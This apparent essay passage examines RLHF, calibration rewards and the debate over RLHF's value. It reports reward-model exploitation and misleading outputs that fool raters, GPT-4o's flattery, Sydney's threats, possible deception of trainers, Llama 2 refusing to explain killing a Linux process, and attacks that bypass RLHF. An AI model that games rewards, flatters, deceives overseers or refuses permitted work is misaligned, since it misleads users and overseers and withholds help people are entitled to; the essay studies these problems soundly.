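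Two later studies suggest that the harm is modest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3 8B. After RLVR on mathematics, ECE fell by 3 points on mathematics and rose by 5 on general questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed with each other. In three models that had already been post-trained, RLVR changed the average ECE by little more than a point. These models were poorly calibrated to begin with, and RLVR did not reward better calibration.

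### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model that reasons at length can be a poor judge of a problem at the start and a good judge of its solution at the end. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems:

- SFT on correct solutions by a stronger model;
- reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward;
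- *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token.

They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. Before the reasoning began, they checked whether confidence was higher on problems the model later solved. After the reasoning ended, they checked whether a vote among the most confident tenth of the solutions was more accurate than a vote among all of them. The table gives averages over four tests.

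| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The confidence of the model trained with reinforcement learning was the worst predictor of success before reasoning and the best afterwards. Its initial AUROC of 32% means that it tended to be more confident about problems it would fail, but its confidence in right and wrong solutions separated quickly once it had chosen an approach. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but late in the reasoning it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

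The SFT model's confidence during reasoning was the most useful signal for deciding which attempts to abandon. On AIME 2024, a math competition, stopping the least confident attempts early enough to save 70% of the tokens raised the SFT model's accuracy from 19% to 27%. The model trained with reinforcement learning gained less, and lost some of that gain when the researchers stopped attempts more aggressively.

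These results fit the view that a model can become overconfident without losing its information about its own errors. A developer who knows where to find that information can still recover some of it after reinforcement learning. However, the study measures whether the model is more confident in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, not whether solutions given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. It covers only one model and only mathematics, and two of the four tests have just 30 problems each. SFT and distillation also had help from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning did not.

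### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the model has to state its confidence and loses points when that confidence is wrong. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. Their reward is

z − (c − z)².

The subtracted term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to two answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance.

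| Answer given | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier one | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Likelier one | 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Likelier one | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Other one | 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The model does best by giving the likelier answer and stating its true chance of being right. This holds in general, because for an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

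p² − (c − p)².

The second term disappears when c equals p, and the first grows with p.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The choice of scoring rule also matters. If the logarithmic score, which many forecasters use, replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, which is less than the 0 a model would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

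The Brier reward cut ECE on HotpotQA to 3 points, compared with 37 under ordinary RLVR, and accuracy was only a point lower. On the six other tests, ECE was 21 points, compared with 46 under RLVR. AUROC was close to 70% both on HotpotQA and on the other tests. The model had learned something general about its own reliability, though it remained much too confident on unfamiliar material.

Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training can stall because models rarely state low confidence to begin with. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even when they were wrong. A model learns only from the answers it produces, so it has few chances to learn when low confidence is accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and always states a confidence of either 95% or 30%. If it states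 30% in only one answer in a hundred, training pushes it towards that accurate figure about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two equally often.

After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3 8B still used only a few high values to report its confidence. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their fix is a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 60% and the wrong ones 10%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, and it learns the reasoning only from correct answers.

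| Qwen3 8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4 | 72% | 46.9 | 66% |
| RLVR | 31.5 | 73% | 51.5 | 64% |
| Brier reward | 14.5 | 82% | 31.2 | 69% |
| SFT repair, then Brier reward | 8.6 | 86% | 18.2 | 71% |

The repair also improved four other methods that reward well-judged confidence, and it did not reduce accuracy. An error of 18 points on general questions is still too large for someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a drug dose.

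### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Yu and colleagues object to stated confidence itself. They found that a model trained with the Brier reward often gave different confidence figures when it reworded the same answer. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, instead measures confidence by the agreement among repeated answers and trains the model to make that agreement informative.

The model answers each question eight times. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus a weight w times the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns w times the share that disagree with it. Suppose the model is asked for Australia's capital and answers Canberra three times and Sydney five times. At w = 1, each Canberra answer earns 1 + 2/7, or 1.29, and each Sydney answer earns 3/7, or 0.43. If the five wrong answers had named five different cities, each would have earned 1. The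 model therefore learns to give consistent answers when it is right and varied answers when it is wrong, so someone who asks several times can see that the answer is uncertain.

The semantic method lowered three models' average ECE on four sets of short factual questions from 17–26 points to 11–13, and raised their average AUROC from 74–79% to 80–87%. The Brier reward also lowered average ECE, to 16–20 points, but it lowered AUROC too, unlike in the other two studies. The comparison was not quite equal, since the semantic method used 16 answers to each question at test time and the Brier method used one.

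The method improves accuracy less than RLVR does. When the researchers used the agreement reward alone, a Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because scattered wrong answers receive plenty of reward. With both parts of the reward, accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% under RLVR. Part of this shortfall may come from the weight w, which increases from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, a single correct answer among seven different wrong ones receives 1 point, while each wrong one receives 1.2.

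Judging whether answers agree also takes a lot of computation. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs to compare for each question, although a simple count of shared words gave nearly the same ECE. Yu and colleagues tested only short answers, and it is much harder to decide whether two essays or two programs mean the same thing.

### What each alternative solves

| Alternative | Objection it answers | What it inherits from RLHF | What it adds |
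|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback with written principles | Inconsistent raters and unstated criteria, in part | Overoptimisation, amplified biases, one score for everybody | The judging model's own tastes, and labels that hide disagreement |
| Rubrics | Hidden trade-offs between qualities | The same, with weights that somebody must choose | Neglect of whatever the rubric leaves out |
| RLVR | Flattery and convincing errors, if the check is thorough | Overconfidence and exploitation of a faulty reward | A reason to guess |
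| RLVR with a Brier reward | Much of the overconfidence, mostly on familiar tasks | Exploitation of a faulty check | Confidence figures that may cluster at a few values |
| RLVR with a semantic reward | Much of the overconfidence on short questions | Exploitation of a faulty check | Repeated sampling and some loss of accuracy |

The table has no row for narrowing because it depends so much on the training recipe. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety under RLVR, while a semantic reward makes correct answers more alike by design. The table also omits on-policy distillation because it has no reward of its own. A model that learns from an "alignment teacher" can acquire the preferences that shaped the teacher, even if its own training includes no RLHF.

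None of the methods in the table resolves conflicts between people who want different things. Nash learning from human feedback combines people's comparisons differently, but the result still depends on whom the developer asks.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Both rewards for honest confidence require checking whether an answer is right, so they have the same limits as RLVR. No program can determine whether a bedtime story is good, whether an apology has the right tone or whether someone should leave a marriage. It also can't determine how a chatbot should discuss abortion or how much risk justifies refusing a request.

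Many other tasks can be checked only in part. A program can test whether code runs correctly, but a colleague may still find the code hard to maintain. Someone can check each fact in a summary against the source, but which facts to include depends on what readers need. Even in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof line by line, a reader has to judge whether the explanation is clear.

For these tasks, a developer can ask users, hire experts, write principles or use another model to judge the outputs. Each option relies on somebody's preferences, including the ones a judging model learned in training.

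## Who defends RLHF, who attacks it, and why?

Many people who argue about RLHF agree on the measurements but disagree about what the method is for. A company wants an assistant that customers will like this year. Some safety researchers want a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check, and a few critics want to replace language models altogether. A chatbot that satisfies the company may not satisfy the others.

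### Useful engineering

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF and helped build Tülu 3, defends the method but openly discusses its failures. He opened a lecture titled "Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation" with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The slides show a user telling GPT-4o that they feel like both a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o agreeing enthusiastically.

Lambert defends RLHF mainly by pointing to results. *Lecture 1* of the same course gives two reasons to care about post-training: better products such as ChatGPT, and better reasoning in models such as OpenAI's o1. Only the first reason is mainly about RLHF. Lambert also thinks that style matters to people, so evidence that preference tuning mostly changes style is a weak objection to it.

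In the main industrial papers, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also argued from results. Both teams worked for companies that build chatbots, and much of their evidence was raters' approval. That is the right evidence if the aim is an assistant people like, but it won't persuade someone who objects to training models for approval.

### Reform and auditing

Casper and colleagues want developers to repair RLHF, supplement it and open it to inspection. Their 2023 survey has 32 authors, mostly at universities, and none listed an affiliation with a company that sells a leading chatbot. They grant that RLHF has real advantages, such as a reward that is harder to exploit than a handwritten one. Several have also worked on the theory of RLHF or on repairs to it. Korbak had already interpreted RLHF as Bayesian updating, Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell later proved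 the result about the Borda count, and Damani helped develop the Brier reward.

Casper and colleagues, who distinguish tractable problems from fundamental ones, cite an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues call this kind of problem tractable, presumably because a developer can show raters more. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop had much the same fault, and showing raters the outcome of the purchase largely fixed it.

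Other problems remain even when raters have all the information and plenty of time. The survey cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators had no time limit but missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues classify this problem as fundamental, along with models' ability to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' later experiment fits that classification. Their models did not become as misleading when the reward was based on the true answers, but a developer who has the true answers doesn't need RLHF to find them.

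"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" acknowledges that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. For example, it counts evaluators' careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody could eliminate them. The labels don't measure how much harm a problem does. A fundamental problem may hardly matter when a model writes recipes and cover letters, and a tractable one may persist for years because fixing it costs money.

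Casper and colleagues recommend addressing the fundamental problems by either avoiding RLHF or adding other safeguards, preferably several that don't all fail together. They also propose standards for what companies should disclose about their training, so that outsiders can audit it. They surveyed published problems rather than researchers' opinions, so their long list of faults doesn't show how many researchers think RLHF does more harm than good.

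### "Just barely" reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, made a narrower complaint in *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024), which compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo played against itself, received a reward for winning and eventually surpassed the best human players.

Karpathy then imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would pick the board position they liked better from each pair. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions that scored well. Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. A position can look good and still lose the game. Worse, the program would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the reward model's training data, that happened to score very highly.

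According to Karpathy, language models learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. After too much training, a chatbot may answer many prompts by repeating the word "the", because the reward model for some reason scores this highly. Adding such answers to the training data removes them, but the chatbot then finds other bad answers that score well. Developers therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving. Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which true quality peaked and then fell, support this part of his argument.

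In the same post, Karpathy calls RLHF "net useful". Karpathy's favourite reason is that judging a piece of writing, such as a poem about paperclips, is often easier than producing it. Karpathy also thought that RLHF could make models invent fewer facts if the reward model was good enough to catch them, which InstructGPT's apparently was not.

The comparison with Go works best for tasks that have something like a final score. In Go, people's opinion of a position is a poor substitute for winning. A poem about paperclips has no such result, and readers' enjoyment is much closer to the goal. Karpathy recognised this difficulty and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for telling a joke or summarising an article.

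Developers have since found such rewards for mathematics and code. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, described text prediction, SFT and RLHF as the "stable and proven recipe" of earlier years, and RLVR as a major new stage added to it. But The Decoder, in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, reported that Karpathy now considered reward functions in general unreliable and easy to game. Karpathy still preferred reinforcement learning to imitation and expected its use to grow, but thought that real breakthroughs would need other ways of learning. This extends the complaint about human feedback to rewards of any kind, which makes it harder to treat reward exploitation as a special fault of RLHF.

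### A surface repair?

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the standard way of training neural networks, called RLHF "fairly superficial" in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post. He explained that a language model does most of its learning while it learns to predict the next word. People then tell it which responses are good or bad, much as an owner trains a dog to behave. Hinton objects that someone else can take the same model and shape it differently.

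There is good evidence that later training can undo earlier training. Dierking and colleagues restored their models' ability to follow other values with a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Users can also sometimes get around RLHF without retraining the model. In *AI #23*, Zvi Mowshowitz drew attention to a systematic new attack that seemed to defeat RLHF reliably.

However, a change that is easy to reverse need not be harmful. It may even be reassuring, because a developer can also reverse the damage, as Xiao and colleagues did with calibration. Hinton's objection is therefore in tension with the complaint that RLHF ruins a good base model. Both can be true, since a small internal change can alter behaviour a great deal, but a critic who raises both objections has to explain why the harm lasts when the benefits don't. Hinton's worry is also greatest for models with public weights, because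 outsiders can't freely retrain a model whose weights are private.

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the whole approach. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that systems should be safe by design and not through fine-tuning. One slide gives a simple calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

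(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

By the same formula, fine-tuning could help a lot. If it cut e to one in ten thousand, the 1,000-token answer would be correct 90% of the time, and each tenfold cut in e allows equally reliable answers about ten times as long. The formula also assumes that e is the same at every step and that a model never recovers from a mistake, but a model that reasons at length can notice an error and go back. LeCun's slides listed mathematics and tool use among the weaknesses of language models, and both have improved greatly since then. The formula's point about guarantees is still fair, because fine-tuning can make a bad answer rare without making it impossible.

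LeCun's alternative would plan its actions using a *world model*, which predicts the outcome of each possible sequence of actions. The system would score these outcomes by how well they achieved the task and whether they violated fixed safety rules, then carry out the sequence with the best score. Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior in advance, whereas this design would check the predicted outcomes each time before acting.

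In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month as the lecture, Fridman asked why RLHF had transformed language models. LeCun credited the human feedback, adding that some ways of using it are purely supervised and "not really reinforcement learning". He also said that a reward model closely resembles the objective in the planning design, and thought that using it to plan would be much more efficient than using it for fine-tuning.

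Best-of-n sampling is a simple version of this, and it led to overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A planner with a learned objective could presumably exploit errors in that objective too, so LeCun's design would need safety rules that reliably identify harm. Such rules are hard to write for the same reasons that a reward is hard to write by hand.

LeCun has not softened his criticism since. Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs* reproduces an undated tweet in which he jokes that RLHF works even less efficiently on trolls than on language models. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated in September 2025 that these models "are not controllable". Brown University (2026) reported in April that he considered them essentially a dead end. This objection would also apply to a language model trained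 without RLHF, so better raters or a better reward model would not answer it.

### Did the research make AI safer?

Safety researchers separately disagree about whether developing RLHF was a good idea. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post about the method's technical gaps, explicitly leaves aside whether the research harmed the world.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and for a time led its language model team, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), presenting it as a first step. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until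 it could safely turn against its overseers.

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to objected that human judgments cost too much to train on. They saw little point in discussing the deeper flaws of a method nobody could run. Getting RLHF to work would remove that objection and let researchers study the flaws in real systems. It would also supply parts for more ambitious methods, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate still requires learning from an overseer whose time is expensive.

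Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that imitation worked nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that safety researchers were too few to account for much of the progress. Christiano also argued that slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful could backfire, because people would underestimate what models could do and then invest more suddenly when they found out, leaving less time for safety work on nearly dangerous systems. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

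Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. Habryka replied under the essay that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. RLHF had also helped developers control what a chatbot said, and the lack of such control had been the biggest obstacle to earlier chatbots.

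Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. Christiano had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with SFT, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Christiano believed a chatbot that imitated good conversations would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

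Habryka and Christiano moved closer to agreement when they compared the $10 billion with total investment in AI. Habryka put that total at $200–500 billion a year, so the increase was 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano then estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and the race could make matters worse. He also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his estimate RLHF would account for at least four to eight of those weeks.

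These figures are guesses, but some later evidence bears on the assumptions behind them. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to an SFT model of the same size, which suggests that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works. But LIMA and the studies of AI feedback showed how much a chatbot can learn from good examples alone.

A month after the essay, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, so it seemed to offer a natural experiment. One commenter in the thread took its behavior as a sign that imitation could not produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike earlier models without RLHF. It could also search the web, where users planted text to provoke it.

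One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. That could explain why Christiano saw only modest differences while Habryka saw a commercial breakthrough. A company may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers, which barely affect average scores on ordinary tests.

### Does it give false assurance?

A second charge is that RLHF covers up problems, because training away behaviour that looks bad may leave bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano accepted that this could happen but denied that avoiding RLHF would help. He argued that developers would hide the symptoms in cruder ways and would not be forced to find a deeper solution. He added that researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, or train them with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results.

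Both sides can draw on a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their models' errors became more convincing, as the critics had feared, but the researchers found the problem in small models they could study safely, as Christiano had hoped. The GPT-4o update is better evidence for the critics, since OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the model's flattery before its public release.

Some researchers doubt that RLHF made any conceptual progress. A reply to the forum question *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* describes it as ordinary reinforcement learning in which crowdworkers think about each task for a few seconds. Outer alignment means giving a system a goal that matches what people want. Reinforcement learning was the classic example of why this is hard, and the reply argues that hiring people to supply the reward doesn't make it easier. The argument seems right about the hardest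 cases, where people can't tell which action is better, but it undervalues what RLHF achieved in easier ones, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The most sweeping criticism is that the approach will fail for very capable systems, so RLHF is worthless as a first step. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if true, since most of the claimed benefits would not be real. But he thought the difficulties might appear only well beyond human ability, after AI had already helped with safety research. He also thought existing arguments made it plausible that models would deliberately deceive their trainers, but could not justify 90% confidence in it.

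### What did it teach?

Christiano's defence depends partly on whether RLHF helped researchers develop better methods. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano conceded having expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models about as large as Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The models needed to be about a hundred times larger, so researchers could perhaps have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. Christiano considered this the best argument that the work had not had much impact.

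RLHF led to other methods, such as Constitutional AI and RLVR, which each kept part of its training process. But these methods helped make AI more capable as well as easier to direct, so a critic can count them against RLHF.

Christiano's claim that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway has a similar drawback. The more inevitable the method was, the less blame its inventors deserve for speeding up AI, but also the less credit they deserve for whatever researchers learned from it. He answered that developing it early still helped because researchers could start on the next problem sooner. That is consistent, but it means both the benefit and the harm depend on timing, and the miscalculation about model size weakens the benefit. Christiano still stood by the work, but warned that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment.

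### The Linux process

In 2023, a user asked Llama 2's chat model how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model refused to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Several prominent models that year also refused harmless requests because they gave too much weight to single words such as "kill". Lambert recalls people saying that such models had had "too much RLHF".

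Lambert blames over-refusal on the policies of the time. Developers were very cautious, and safety was one of the things they could steer effectively with RLHF, so they used it heavily for that purpose. Researchers later built tests for over-refusal, such as XSTest, and the complaint soon faded. Over-refusal became less of a problem while companies were still using RLHF, which is good evidence that the method did not require it.

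LeCun gave a similar explanation in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, when Fridman brought up Google's Gemini refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. He thought a large company errs on the side of caution because it can't risk offending many of its customers, and he did not think the engineers' politics were the cause. No setting, he said, will satisfy everyone. His remedy was to publish base models and let many groups fine-tune them to suit their own communities, which relies on the same ease of reshaping that worries Hinton.

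On Lambert's explanation, the company rather than RLHF chooses the policy, but RLHF can still exaggerate it. Suppose a reward model trained on requests about killing people adds 0.3 to the score of any refusal when the prompt contains "kill". If the starting model refuses the Linux question 5% of the time, RLHF at λ = 0.1 raises this to 51%. The company decided that refusals should score well, the reward model gave the bonus on the wrong prompts, and strong optimisation made the resulting error common. A developer could fix it with comparisons in which the helpful answer about Linux wins, so the problem is tractable by Casper and colleagues' standard.

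### Why the dispute lasts

People judged those refusals by different standards. A programmer saw a useless answer, while a cautious company might have accepted many such answers to avoid one dangerous reply. Someone worried about far more capable systems would learn little from either result. Better data can't settle which standard should count most.

The term "RLHF" is also ambiguous. People who complained of "too much RLHF" could have meant the reinforcement learning, the example refusals in SFT or the company's safety policy. Even specialists disagree about what the term covers. Commenters on Christiano's essay argued over whether it included the training of text-davinci-002, which had learned to imitate highly rated model answers. One called this a kind of reinforcement learning because it pushes the model towards answers with high ratings. Another objected that imitation does not assign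 credit to earlier steps for later success. If imitation counts as reinforcement learning, Janus's original claim about mode collapse was not clearly a mistake. If it doesn't, the claim was a mistake, and Christiano's comparison of the two davinci models is a fair test of RLHF.

Such questions are much harder to settle because companies rarely release a model's intermediate versions or the human comparisons used in its training. Critics therefore run most of their experiments on small open models. The alignment tax and the loss of calibration both tended to be worse in smaller models, so these experiments may exaggerate both problems. They may also understate the loss of variety, which Springer and colleagues found to be worse in larger models.

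Researchers outside the companies may also be testing a weaker form of RLHF. Lambert says that the need for comparisons between outputs from the current model or its close relatives "is not well documented", and many academic teams use mixed public datasets instead. Defenders can therefore blame a poor result on poor data, and critics can dismiss a company's good result because nobody else can check it.

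Where researchers have shared enough detail, some have changed their minds. Janus withdrew the claim about RLHF after OpenAI's documentation appeared, and Haghtalab, who had helped prove alarming bounds on RLHF's distortion in the voting-theory sense, later co-wrote a more favourable analysis. The disclosure that Casper and colleagues ask for could change minds in other disputes too. If a company published the labellers' instructions, a sample of the comparisons and the model from before and after RLHF, outsiders could see which stage of training taught the model to refuse the question about Linux.
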